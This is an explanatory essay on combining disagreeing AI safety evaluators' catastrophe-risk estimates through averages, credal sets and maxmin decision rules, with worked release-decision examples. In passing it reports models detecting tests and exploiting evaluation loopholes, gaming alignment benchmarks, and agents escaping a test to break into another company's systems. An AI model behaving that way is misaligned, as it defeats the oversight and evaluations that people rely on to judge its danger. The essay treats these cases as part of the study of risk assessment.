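# Reporting Disagreement Among AI Safety Evaluators as a Set of Risk Estimates: Maxmin and Imprecise Pooling

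## What safety evaluators estimate and how their estimates can be combined

An AI safety evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI model, or reviews evidence about it, and judges how dangerous it is. The companies that build models, government institutes and a handful of outside nonprofits all do this work. Evaluators can disagree, sometimes by a lot, about the probability that a model will cause a disaster. Whoever reports on the model must then either give a single average of their estimates or report the full set of estimates, along with every weighted average between them.

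Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one group report. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) date the formal study of pooling rules to the 1960s at the latest and warn that no pooling method suits every occasion. In their opening example, three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. AI safety evaluators would pool risk estimates. A risk estimate is an evaluator's probability that a stated harm will happen under stated conditions and within a stated time.

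### From a test score to a probability of harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could enable a particular actor to carry out, or in some cases could carry out itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model can do well on an alignment evaluation and still be dangerous, because an obedient model may do what a malicious user tells it to.

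Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score the results. Estimating risk from these scores also requires considering who might use the model. The CSIS primer compares the things someone needs to cause harm, such as money, expertise, and materials, to the rungs of a ladder. A state laboratory or a criminal gang starts with many rungs in place, and a novice starts with few. The model adds some, and the danger depends on how many are still missing.

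The gap can be wide in biology. In one study that CSIS cites, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. A trial with 153 participants tested laboratory work instead of protocol writing, and it found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may well be out of date.

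An evaluator who wants a probability of catastrophe has to multiply the chance that the model has the capability, the chance that, if it does, someone misuses it or it fails dangerously, and the chance that the misuse or failure leads to catastrophe. For illustration, suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, each estimate the probability that releasing a certain model leads to a catastrophe within a year.

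| Evaluator | Capability | Misuse or failure, given capability | Catastrophe, given both | Yearly risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

All three evaluators agree on what the tests showed, but C's risk estimate is fifty times A's. The difference comes entirely from the two steps that the capability test did not measure.

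Even the first column is less reliable than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. It also records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted on a possibility rather than an estimated probability.

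### Who evaluates, and on what terms

Developers run their own tests and publish their own risk reports. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and tracks measures such as how long a hacking task they can finish unaided, and the United States has its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best-known outside group is METR, a nonprofit that has published evaluations of models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It has tested some models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, with no company involvement.

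Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only shortly before its release. That changed in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The terms of access matter for combining estimates later. Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR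 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their arrangements differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain the limits of their work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid pilot. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

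Critics made the same complaint about the whole program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

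Work based on deep access is also harder for outsiders to verify. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about redactions in a METR report on AI research at Anthropic, the company declined to provide the full text. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026), the company's letter of December 4, conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A reader who gives METR's estimate more weight than another evaluator's therefore does so partly on trust.

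### Why their estimates differ

Evaluators sometimes disagree because they have seen different evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator inside the company and one outside it could therefore reach very different risk estimates, even if both reasoned perfectly.

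Pooling works poorly when evaluators hold different evidence, whether the result is an average or a set. Say two evaluators both start at 1%. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and each moves to about 4.8%. Any average of their estimates is also 4.8%, and so is every member of the set. But suppose the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether catastrophe is coming, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Someone who had both findings should then be at about 20%. The evaluators therefore need to share their evidence before anyone pools their estimates, and redaction makes that harder.

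Evaluators read the same evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game those benchmarks. One evaluator can find a good score reassuring while another gives it little weight.

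Philosophers call this situation peer disagreement, and Elkin and Pettigrew review the large literature on it. Peers, in the strict sense, share all their evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 a person and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should move toward the other's answer, and Adam Elga argues that each should give both answers equal weight. Thomas Kelly has defended keeping one's own answer, at least when one's original reasoning was good. An underlying dispute is whether the same body of evidence can ever justify more than one attitude to a claim. If it can't, at least two of the estimates 0.1%, 1% and 5% are mistaken when they come from the same evidence, and the set preserves those mistakes. If it can, all three may be reasonable, and an average hides that. Evaluators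 with unequal access are not peers in the strict sense, so the argument for equal weights does not automatically apply to them.

Evaluators sometimes seem to disagree because they answered different questions. For example, an estimate of 1% a year is close to an estimate of 5% over five years, since a constant 1% a year compounds to 4.9% over that period. Verdicts in words can also differ this way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Pooling these two findings would be meaningless because they answer different questions. Before combining estimates, one should check that they cover the same harm, actor, safeguards and time period.

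### One average or a set

Let A, B and C pass that check, so that 0.1%, 1% and 5% are three estimates of the same event. The obvious summary is a linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average with fixed weights that sum to one. With equal weights it is

(0.1% + 1% + 5%) / 3 ≈ 2.03%.

C supplies more than four fifths of that total. The geometric mean multiplies the figures and takes the cube root:

(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0079, or 0.79%.

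A geometric pool also rescales the geometric means so that they sum to 100%. The geometric mean of the three probabilities of catastrophe is 0.79%, and that of the three probabilities of *no* catastrophe is about 97.94%. Rescaling changes the pooled probability of catastrophe from 0.79% to 0.80%. The correction hardly matters for small probabilities. The median estimate is 1%.

The average is therefore 2.03% with the arithmetic mean but 0.80% with the geometric mean, because the two methods treat extreme estimates differently. If A's estimate dropped from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, to 2.00%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%. If A's estimate were zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever B and C estimated. The arithmetic mean also depends on when one averages. Averaging the three evaluators' estimates at each step of the earlier table and then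 multiplying the averages gives 1.63% instead of 2.03%.

The alternative is to report a set of probability functions, all treated as admissible, which philosophers also call a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinion, and in this case the members are actual evaluators. Including every weighted average of the three estimates in the set gives their convex hull. For a single event, this is the interval from the lowest estimate to the highest, here 0.1% to 5%. The interval contains 2.03% and 0.80%, but also values nobody proposed, such as 3.7%.

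This interval doesn't show which of its values are more likely, so it shouldn't be read as a distribution with the truth probably near the midpoint, 2.55%. Nor does it come with a 90% or 95% probability of containing the right figure. It also doesn't reflect how many evaluators hold each view, which is a real drawback compared with an average. If nine more evaluators all estimated 1%, the mean would fall to about 1.26%, but the interval would not change.

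The average doesn't show that the evaluators disagree, since three evaluators who all said 2.03% would produce the same mean as A, B and C. Neither report shows how much evidence supports an estimate. An estimate of 1% looks the same whether the evaluator spent a year inside a company or an afternoon with the public model.

Intervals also lose information when there is more than one harm, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes. For example, two evaluators might assess a cyber catastrophe and a biological one that cannot both happen. One gives 5% to the cyber catastrophe and 0.1% to the biological one, and the other gives the reverse. Each harm gets the interval 0.1% to 5%, so a reader who has only the intervals might think the total probability could be anything from 0.2% to 10%. Both evaluators put the total at 5.1%, and the full set of probability functions preserves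 that agreement.

### Reporting a set and deciding by its worst member

A report can keep the whole set of estimates without committing anyone to act on the most alarming one. Such a commitment requires a separate decision rule. The best known is the maxmin rule of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which one chooses the action whose lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities is highest.

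Suppose a company will release the model only if the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 3%. Given the same report, it would release the model if it used the equal-weight average (the linear pool), which is 2.03%, but not if it used the highest estimate in the set, which is 5%. If the limit were 2%, the choice between averages would also matter, because the linear pool is just above 2% and the geometric pool is well below it. The choice of method wouldn't affect the decision at a limit of 10%, where every method would allow release, or at 0.05%, where none would.

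The form of the report limits which decision rules a reader can use. A reader who has all three estimates can still average them with whatever weights seem right. A reader who has only the mean, 2.03%, cannot recover C's 5% and so cannot decide by the worst case. A reader who has only the interval from 0.1% to 5% cannot compute the mean, because the interval leaves out B's 1%.

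## Ellsberg's urn and the Gilboa-Schmeidler maxmin rule

The maxmin rule grew out of a puzzle about bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the best known, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and the player does not know how many there are of each of those two colors. The player chooses between bets I and II on the color of one ball, and then between bets III and IV.

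| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. Bet I has a known one-third chance of winning and bet IV a known two-thirds chance, while the chances for bets II and III depend on the unknown mix. Economists call uncertainty with known probabilities risk and uncertainty with unknown probabilities ambiguity.

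No probabilities r, b and y for the three colors can justify both choices. Someone who prefers bet I to bet II must think red is more likely than black, so r > b. Someone who prefers IV to III must have b + y > r + y, so b > r. The contradiction holds however much the player likes money or dislikes risk, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes.

The choices also break the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Without the yellow column, the two pairs are identical. Savage himself made the usual choices when offered bets of this kind, and he stuck to them.

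It is less clear how many people share this preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust across many experiments but cites others in which it was rarer. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people become indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bet, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Some economists suspect that the preference is a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers you a bet may have rigged it. Neither the experiments nor this explanation settles whether the choices are defensible, which is what matters for a rule about how to act.

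A set of probabilities fits the choices. Let red have probability 1/3, black any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and value each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. Bet I is then worth 1/3, and bet II is worth 0, its value if there are no black balls. Bet III is worth 1/3, its value if there are no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth 2/3.

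The set can be much narrower than this. A player who is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls values bet II at 2/9 and bet III at 5/9, and makes the same choices. The set only needs to include some probabilities of black below 1/3 and some above it. If the player instead used the midpoint of the range, the probability of black would be 1/3 and she would be indifferent between the bets in each pair.

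### The rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, built a general theory on this way of valuing bets, and published the final version in 1989. They treat an option as an act, f, which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For the urn, the states are the three colors. The value of an act is

J(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

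where u gives the utility of each outcome, C is a set of probability functions over the states, and E_p is the expected value under one member p of that set. The decision maker chooses the act with the highest J(f).

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from six conditions on a person's preferences. Four are common in decision theory:

- *Weak order*: she can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
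- *Monotonicity*: if f is at least as good as g in every state, she ranks f at least as high as g.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers f to g and g to h, then a small enough chance of h in place of f does not make f worse than g, and a small enough chance of f in place of h does not make h better than g.
- *Non-degeneracy*: she is not indifferent among all acts.

The two unusual conditions, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, concern mixtures. A half-and-half mixture of two acts is, in each state, a coin toss between what the two acts would pay in that state. The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory says that if f is better than g, then f mixed with any third act h is better than g mixed with h in the same proportions. Certainty-independence requires this only when h pays the same in every state.

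The urn shows why the restriction matters. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst case of 0, so a maxmin player is indifferent between them. Mixing the bet on yellow with itself leaves its worst case at 0. If she instead mixes the bets on black and yellow equally, she wins half the time when either color is drawn. Since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the split between the two colors. The mixture hedges away the ambiguity, so she prefers it to the bet on yellow. Full independence would require her to be indifferent between the two, because she started with two equally good bets and mixed each with the same third bet, the one on yellow.

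A constant act offers no such hedge. If h has utility c in every state, then a half-and-half mixture of f and h has the worst case

½ × (worst case of f) + ½ × c,

and the same goes for g, so the order of the two cannot change. Gilboa and Schmeidler add a psychological point, that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily and so are less likely to reverse their preference.

Uncertainty aversion is the condition that if a person finds two acts equally good, she finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. The other five conditions don't by themselves imply the maxmin rule, because an optimist who valued every act by its highest expected utility would also meet them. She would violate uncertainty aversion, since she would value the bets on black and yellow at 2/3 each but an equal mixture of them at only 1/3.

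### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

By the theorem, anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if she had a utility function u and a set C and followed the maxmin rule. Conversely, anyone who follows the maxmin rule meets the conditions, provided she does not value all outcomes equally, which non-degeneracy rules out. The set C is closed, so it includes its boundary, and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. Her preferences determine C uniquely, and they determine u except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

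The proof constructs C from the preferences. For constant acts, certainty-independence reduces to ordinary independence, which gives u. Every other act then gets the utility of the sure outcome that the person finds equally good. Because she likes hedging, the value of a mixture is never below the average value of its parts. So for each act there is a linear function that equals her valuation at that act and is never below her valuation at any other. Each of these linear functions is the expected value under some probability function. C consists of these probability functions and their averages.

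So C describes the person's choices, and the theorem does not connect it to her evidence. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues stress in *Attitude toward imprecise information* (2008) that nothing in the theory supports reading C as the probabilities compatible with what she knows, because her information is not part of the model. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues agree in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010), which Schmeidler co-wrote, that C need not match any set the decision maker is given.

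A company that applies the rule to a panel of evaluators, using their estimates as the set C, makes its own assumption. That assumption may be sensible, but the theorem does not justify using the entire range from 0.1% to 5% rather than part of it.

### A release decision

Evaluators A, B and C from the earlier example put the probability p of a catastrophe within a year of full release at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, respectively. The company can release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. Full release brings a benefit of 3 and a catastrophe brings a loss of 100, so the expected value of full release is 3 − 100p. Restricted release brings a benefit of 1, and all three evaluators accept that it cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15% of p, so its expected value is 1 − 15p. Holding the model back is worth 0.

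| Probability p | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (A) | 2.90 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1% (B) | 2.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2.03% (equal-weight mean) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5% (C) | −2.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

A company that uses the mean chooses full release, while one that uses maxmin compares the worst cases, −2, 0.25 and 0, and chooses restricted release. The form of the report therefore changes the decision. An advantage of the mean is that it ranks the three options without any further rule, whereas the set needs one.

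Full release is better than restricted release when p is below about 2.35%, and restricted release is better than holding back when p is below about 6.7%. The mean of 2.03% is close to the first limit, so giving C modestly more weight would switch the average-based choice to restricted release too.

Adding all the weighted averages of the estimates to the set makes no difference under maxmin. Each option's value is linear in p, so its lowest value over the interval is always at one end, and both ends are estimates that evaluators gave.

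The highest risk estimate determines the choice in this example only because holding back carries no risk, so it would be wrong to summarize maxmin as "the highest risk estimate governs". Suppose instead that the model is good at finding and repairing security flaws, so that holding it back leaves those flaws open to attackers. The evaluators disagree about this danger as well, and put the probability of a catastrophe from holding back between 0 and 4%, again with a loss of 100. The worst case is still −2 for full release but is now −4 for holding back, so if these are the only options, a company using maxmin releases the model.

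It would do so even if C, who gives the 5%, sees no danger in withholding the model. C would then favor withholding, but someone else's 4% sets the worst case for that option. Maxmin takes the most pessimistic estimate for *each option separately*, and those estimates can come from different people. A company that assigns zero risk to withholding, without asking anyone what harm it might cause, biases the comparison toward withholding.

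### Rival rules for the same set

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the assumption that a person can compare every pair of options. Under his unanimity rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. When the ranking differs across the set, his inertia assumption is that people keep the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

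In the original release example, all three evaluators rank restricted release above holding back, but A and B rank full release above restricted release and C does not. If the company is holding the model back now, it moves to restricted release but no further. If it has already released the model fully, it keeps the full release in place, because A and B object to any restriction. The same estimates lead to different actions depending on where the company started. That may describe how institutions behave, but it is hard to defend as advice about catastrophic risk.

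Two other rules, maximality and E-admissibility, narrow the options without forcing a single choice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare them with maxmin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Maximality rules out an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best under at least one probability in the set. In the release example, both rules eliminate holding back and leave full and restricted release.

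Maxmin, E-admissibility and maximality give different results in an example from Schervish and colleagues. There are two possible states, and the probability of the first lies between 25% and 75%. Option f pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, g pays 1 in the second and nothing in the first, and h pays 0.4 for certain. The worst-case expected value of both f and g is 0.25, so maxmin selects h. At every probability in the set, however, either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5, so h is never the best option. E-admissibility therefore excludes h, while maximality keeps all three options. If the probabilities came from a panel of experts, a decision maker using maxmin would take an option that no member of the panel would choose. This counts less against maxmin if the decision maker can toss a coin between f and g, because the toss has an expected value of 0.5 in either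 state and maxmin ranks it above h.

Including the weighted averages in the set can change which options are E-admissible, but not which option maxmin picks. Suppose the company could also stage the release, and that this is worth 2.1 − 60p. Staging is the best option only when p is between 2.25% and about 2.44%. None of the three evaluators gave a figure in that range, so staging is not E-admissible if the set contains only their estimates, but it is if the set also contains the averages.

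Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* that E-admissibility and maximality leave fewer options as the set of probabilities shrinks. Maxmin usually yields a single choice even under complete ignorance. A company facing a deadline might see this as an advantage, but a reader who wants to know how much the evidence supports might see it as a drawback.

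Several other rules also select a single option, but give the worst case less weight or use it differently. The alpha-maxmin rule scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utility, with weight α on the worst. Full release scores 2.9 − 4.9α and restricted release about 0.99 − 0.74α, so the company releases fully if α is below about 0.46. Gajdos and colleagues object that someone who follows this rule can never behave as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The rule also doesn't specify how to choose α.

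Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed, the company chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The largest shortfall is 2.25 for full release, if evaluator C is right, 1.92 for restricted release, if evaluator A is right, and 2.90 for holding back. The company therefore chooses restricted release, as it does under maxmin. But if restricted release were unavailable, it would release fully under minimax regret and hold back under maxmin.

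Regret also depends on options the company would never choose. Suppose release without safeguards were also available, worth 4 − 250p. Its value of 3.75 at A's estimate would raise the largest shortfall of restricted release to 2.77, while that of full release would stay at 2.25. The company would now prefer full release to restricted release. Adding an option can't reverse a preference this way under maxmin, because each option's score is independent of the others.

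Like an average, the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji requires weights on the evaluators. The company calculates an option's expected utility under each estimate, passes the results through a curve that counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and averages them. With equal weights and the curve −e^(−ax), a higher a means more aversion to ambiguity. At a = 0.1, full release is worth as much as a certain utility of 0.73, and restricted release 0.69. At a = 1, the figures are −0.93 and 0.64. As a grows further, the ranking approaches that of maxmin. A reader needs every estimate to use this model, but in this example needs only the two ends of the interval to use maxmin, alpha-maxmin or minimax regret.

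### How caution turns unanimity into maxmin

Gilboa and colleagues argue that unanimity and maxmin complement each other. They call a choice *objectively* rational if the decision maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively* rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They model objective rationality by unanimity over a set of probabilities, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. Since she must eventually choose, she needs a second, complete ranking.

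Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires her to keep every unanimous preference. Caution requires her to rank a sure option at least as high as an uncertain one unless the case for the uncertain one is unanimous. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given the other axioms, she meets both conditions exactly when her second ranking is maxmin, with the same set and utilities as the first. They don't need to assume uncertainty aversion separately, because it follows from Caution.

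In the release example, all three evaluators agree that full release is at least as good as a sure −2, so by Consistency the company must value it at −2 or more. C values full release at only −2, so the evaluators do not all agree that it is at least as good as a sure −1.9, and by Caution the company must rank the sure −1.9 at least as high as full release. The same holds for every sure amount above −2, so the company must value full release at exactly −2. By the same reasoning, it values restricted release at exactly 0.25 and ranks it first.

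The argument is useful because it separates what the panel has established from what the decision maker adds. Restricted release is better than holding back, whichever of the three evaluators is right, and the company can defend that to anyone who accepts the set and the payoffs. Preferring restricted to full release depends on Caution, which the decision maker supplies. The mean of 2.03% doesn't show which comparisons are unanimous.

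Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is much more demanding than Consistency. If the company drops Caution but keeps the maxmin axioms, it can apply maxmin to a smaller set within the original one. If it also accepts full independence, the smaller set shrinks to a single probability function, and maxmin reduces to ordinary expected utility.

### Is maxmin too cautious?

The maxmin rule can forgo a possible gain much larger than the loss it avoids. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 for certain. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value is between 2.28 and 2.70. A maxmin player takes the sure 2.35, giving up as much as 0.35 in expectation to avoid an expected shortfall of at most 0.07.

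With a panel, the rule also gives members with extreme estimates great power. If C's estimate rose from 5% to 7%, restricted release would be worth −0.05 in the worst case and the company would hold the model back, no matter how many colleagues estimated 0.1%. An evaluator who wants a particular outcome and knows that the company uses maxmin has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The usual reply is that the fault lies with the set, since the theorem never required anyone to put every reported figure into it. Which weightings of the evaluators deserve a place is a separate question, but one can also shrink the set by formula. Gajdos and colleagues axiomatize a rule that pulls the whole set toward its center. An option's value is then

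ε × (worst expected utility) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the center),

where ε runs from 0, which is ordinary expected utility, to 1, which is maxmin over the entire set. They note that Ellsberg had already suggested a formula of this type. It suits his description of how people behave: they don't actually expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate.

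How much this softens the decision depends on the center. For a single event, Gajdos and colleagues use the midpoint of the interval, here 2.55%. At that value restricted release already beats full release, 0.62 to 0.45, so the company chooses restricted release for every ε. If the center is instead the evaluators' mean of 2.03%, the company releases fully when ε is below about 0.11. Even a small weight on the worst case therefore overturns the choice based on the mean, so this only partly answers the objection.

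Some recent evidence from machine learning suggests that maxmin need not reduce average performance much when data constrain the set of probabilities. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that gives a set of probabilities for each case, which is wider when the predictor has seen fewer similar examples. They then applied maxmin to losses above a threshold. In classification, with shifted data and in reinforcement learning, their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance. Unlike these sets, however, an interval between disagreeing evaluators often does not reflect how much evidence there is.

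### Changes of plan and unwelcome news

Schervish and colleagues object that maxmin leads to incoherence when decisions come in sequence. Ellsberg's urn shows the problem. A maxmin player prefers bet IV, on black or yellow, to bet III, on red or yellow, because the worst-case probability of winning is 2/3 for bet IV and 1/3 for bet III. Before she sees the ball, she learns that it is not yellow. Bet IV now wins only on black and bet III only on red.

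She updates every probability in her set. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 and now lies anywhere from 1/3 to 1, a widening that philosophers call dilation. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The lowest probabilities of winning are now 1/3 for bet III and 0 for bet IV, so she will pay a small fee to switch to bet III. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. By following maxmin at each step, she ends up with bet III minus a fee whenever the ball is not yellow, although she could have chosen bet III at the start without paying the fee.

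The same example shows how someone can refuse free information. Suppose she can choose her bet before or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses before, she takes bet IV, which has a worst case of 2/3. If she waits, she knows she will take bet III whenever the ball isn't yellow, and judged in advance, that plan has a worst case of only 1/3. She therefore prefers to choose without the information. This never happens to someone with a single probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1967 result by I. J. Good, roughly that new information always has positive expected value, and adds that Bradley and Steele think part of the result still holds for sets of probabilities.

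One reply is that the player can commit to bet IV in advance. If she sticks to it, she keeps the worst case of 2/3 and has no reason to avoid the news. But when the time comes, she has to act against her current maxmin preference, and that needs a justification. Institutions can commit more easily than individuals, by publishing a rule beforehand and making it hard to break.

A maxmin player can sometimes avoid passing up a sure gain by looking ahead. Elga describes two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of completely unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has a worst case of −10, so a maxmin player who judges them one at a time refuses both and misses a guaranteed gain of 5. A player who looks ahead sees that once she holds the first bet she will want the second, because together they pay 5 for certain, so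 she accepts both.

Schervish and colleagues prove that someone who follows maxmin, maximality or E-admissibility will never accept several bets that together are certain to lose money, as long as she accepts only bets that her rule favors over not betting. So the inconsistency doesn't amount to the classic proof of irrationality, in which a person accepts such a set of bets.

The original release decision, in which holding back is worth 0, has neither problem. Full and restricted release both get worse as p rises, so a company using maxmin always acts like an ordinary expected utility maximizer who believes C's estimate of 5%. Suppose the company can run one more test, and all three evaluators agree that the test raises an alarm half the time if full release would end in catastrophe and 10% of the time if it would not. The company plans to hold the model back after an alarm and release it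 to vetted customers otherwise. Even in the worst case, this plan is worth about 0.5, twice the 0.25 of restricted release without the test, so the company wants to run the test. The company is no longer guaranteed to avoid the two problems if the evaluators also disagree about the risk of withholding the model, because the worst cases for release and for holding back can then come from different estimates in the set, as they do with the bets on the urn.

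## Nine experts against one: which weightings of the experts to keep

A decision maker who uses the maxmin rule still has to choose which probabilities to put in her set. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, imagine an investor considering a venture that will fail badly if the globe warms by 3 to 4 degrees Celsius in the next ten years. She asks experts for the probability of that much warming. Suppose nine say 0.4 and one says 0.1. The convex hull of their estimates is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. The hull would be the same if nine said 0.1 and one said 0.4.

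An equal-weight average reflects how many experts hold each view, since it is 0.37 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. But it commits the investor to a single probability when the experts could not agree on one. Crès and colleagues suggest that she choose a *set of weights*, Λ. Each member of Λ divides a total weight of 1 among the experts and produces one linear pool, and she keeps all of these pools. If Λ has only one member, the result is an ordinary average, and if it contains every possible weighting, the result is the convex hull. Any set in between lets her trust some experts more than others, take account of how many share a view, and still keep "a healthy degree of doubt".

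Suppose she shares half the weight equally among the ten experts and lets the other half be divided among them in any way. Each expert has between 5% and 55% of the weight. When nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1, the equal half contributes 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185. The free half adds between 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so her set runs from 0.235 to 0.385. When nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4, the equal half contributes 0.065, and the set runs from 0.115 to 0.265.

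| Weights she allows | Nine say 0.4, one says 0.1 | Nine say 0.1, one says 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Half equal, half free | 0.235 to 0.385 | 0.115 to 0.265 |
| Any weights | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The choice of weights can change what she does. If the venture is worth 3 without the warming and −7 with it, its expected value is 3 − 10p, while declining is worth 0. When nine experts say 0.4, she declines whichever row of the table she uses. When nine say 0.1, she declines under maxmin over the whole hull, because the lone 0.4 gives the venture a worst case of −1. With half the weight free, the worst case is 0.35 and she invests, as she would with the average.

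Sharing half the weight equally values each option halfway between its average valuation across the experts and its worst one. This is the shrinking formula of Gajdos and colleagues with ε = 1/2 and the experts' mean as the center. If she instead capped each expert's weight at 20%, her set would be 0.34 to 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 to 0.16 in the second. The cap limits how far one dissenter can move the result, but it also lets her ignore the dissenter, which the 5% minimum doesn't.

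The investor needs all ten estimates for this, and if she wants to trust some experts more than others, she also needs to know which expert gave each estimate. The count is worth keeping only if the experts' judgments are at least partly independent. If nine of them relied on the same data and model while the tenth did separate work, she might reasonably treat the nine as one source. Weighting the two sources equally would give 0.25 in both cases.

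### Experts who report ranges

Experts can be unsure too, and a statistical study often supports a range better than a single figure. Crès and colleagues therefore let each expert i have a set of probabilities, Ci. The decision maker's own set is

C0 = {Σ λi pi : λ in Λ, pi in Ci}.

That is, she takes one probability from each expert's set, averages them using an allowed weighting, and collects the results for every possible choice of probabilities and weighting. She then uses maxmin over C0 to value each option f.

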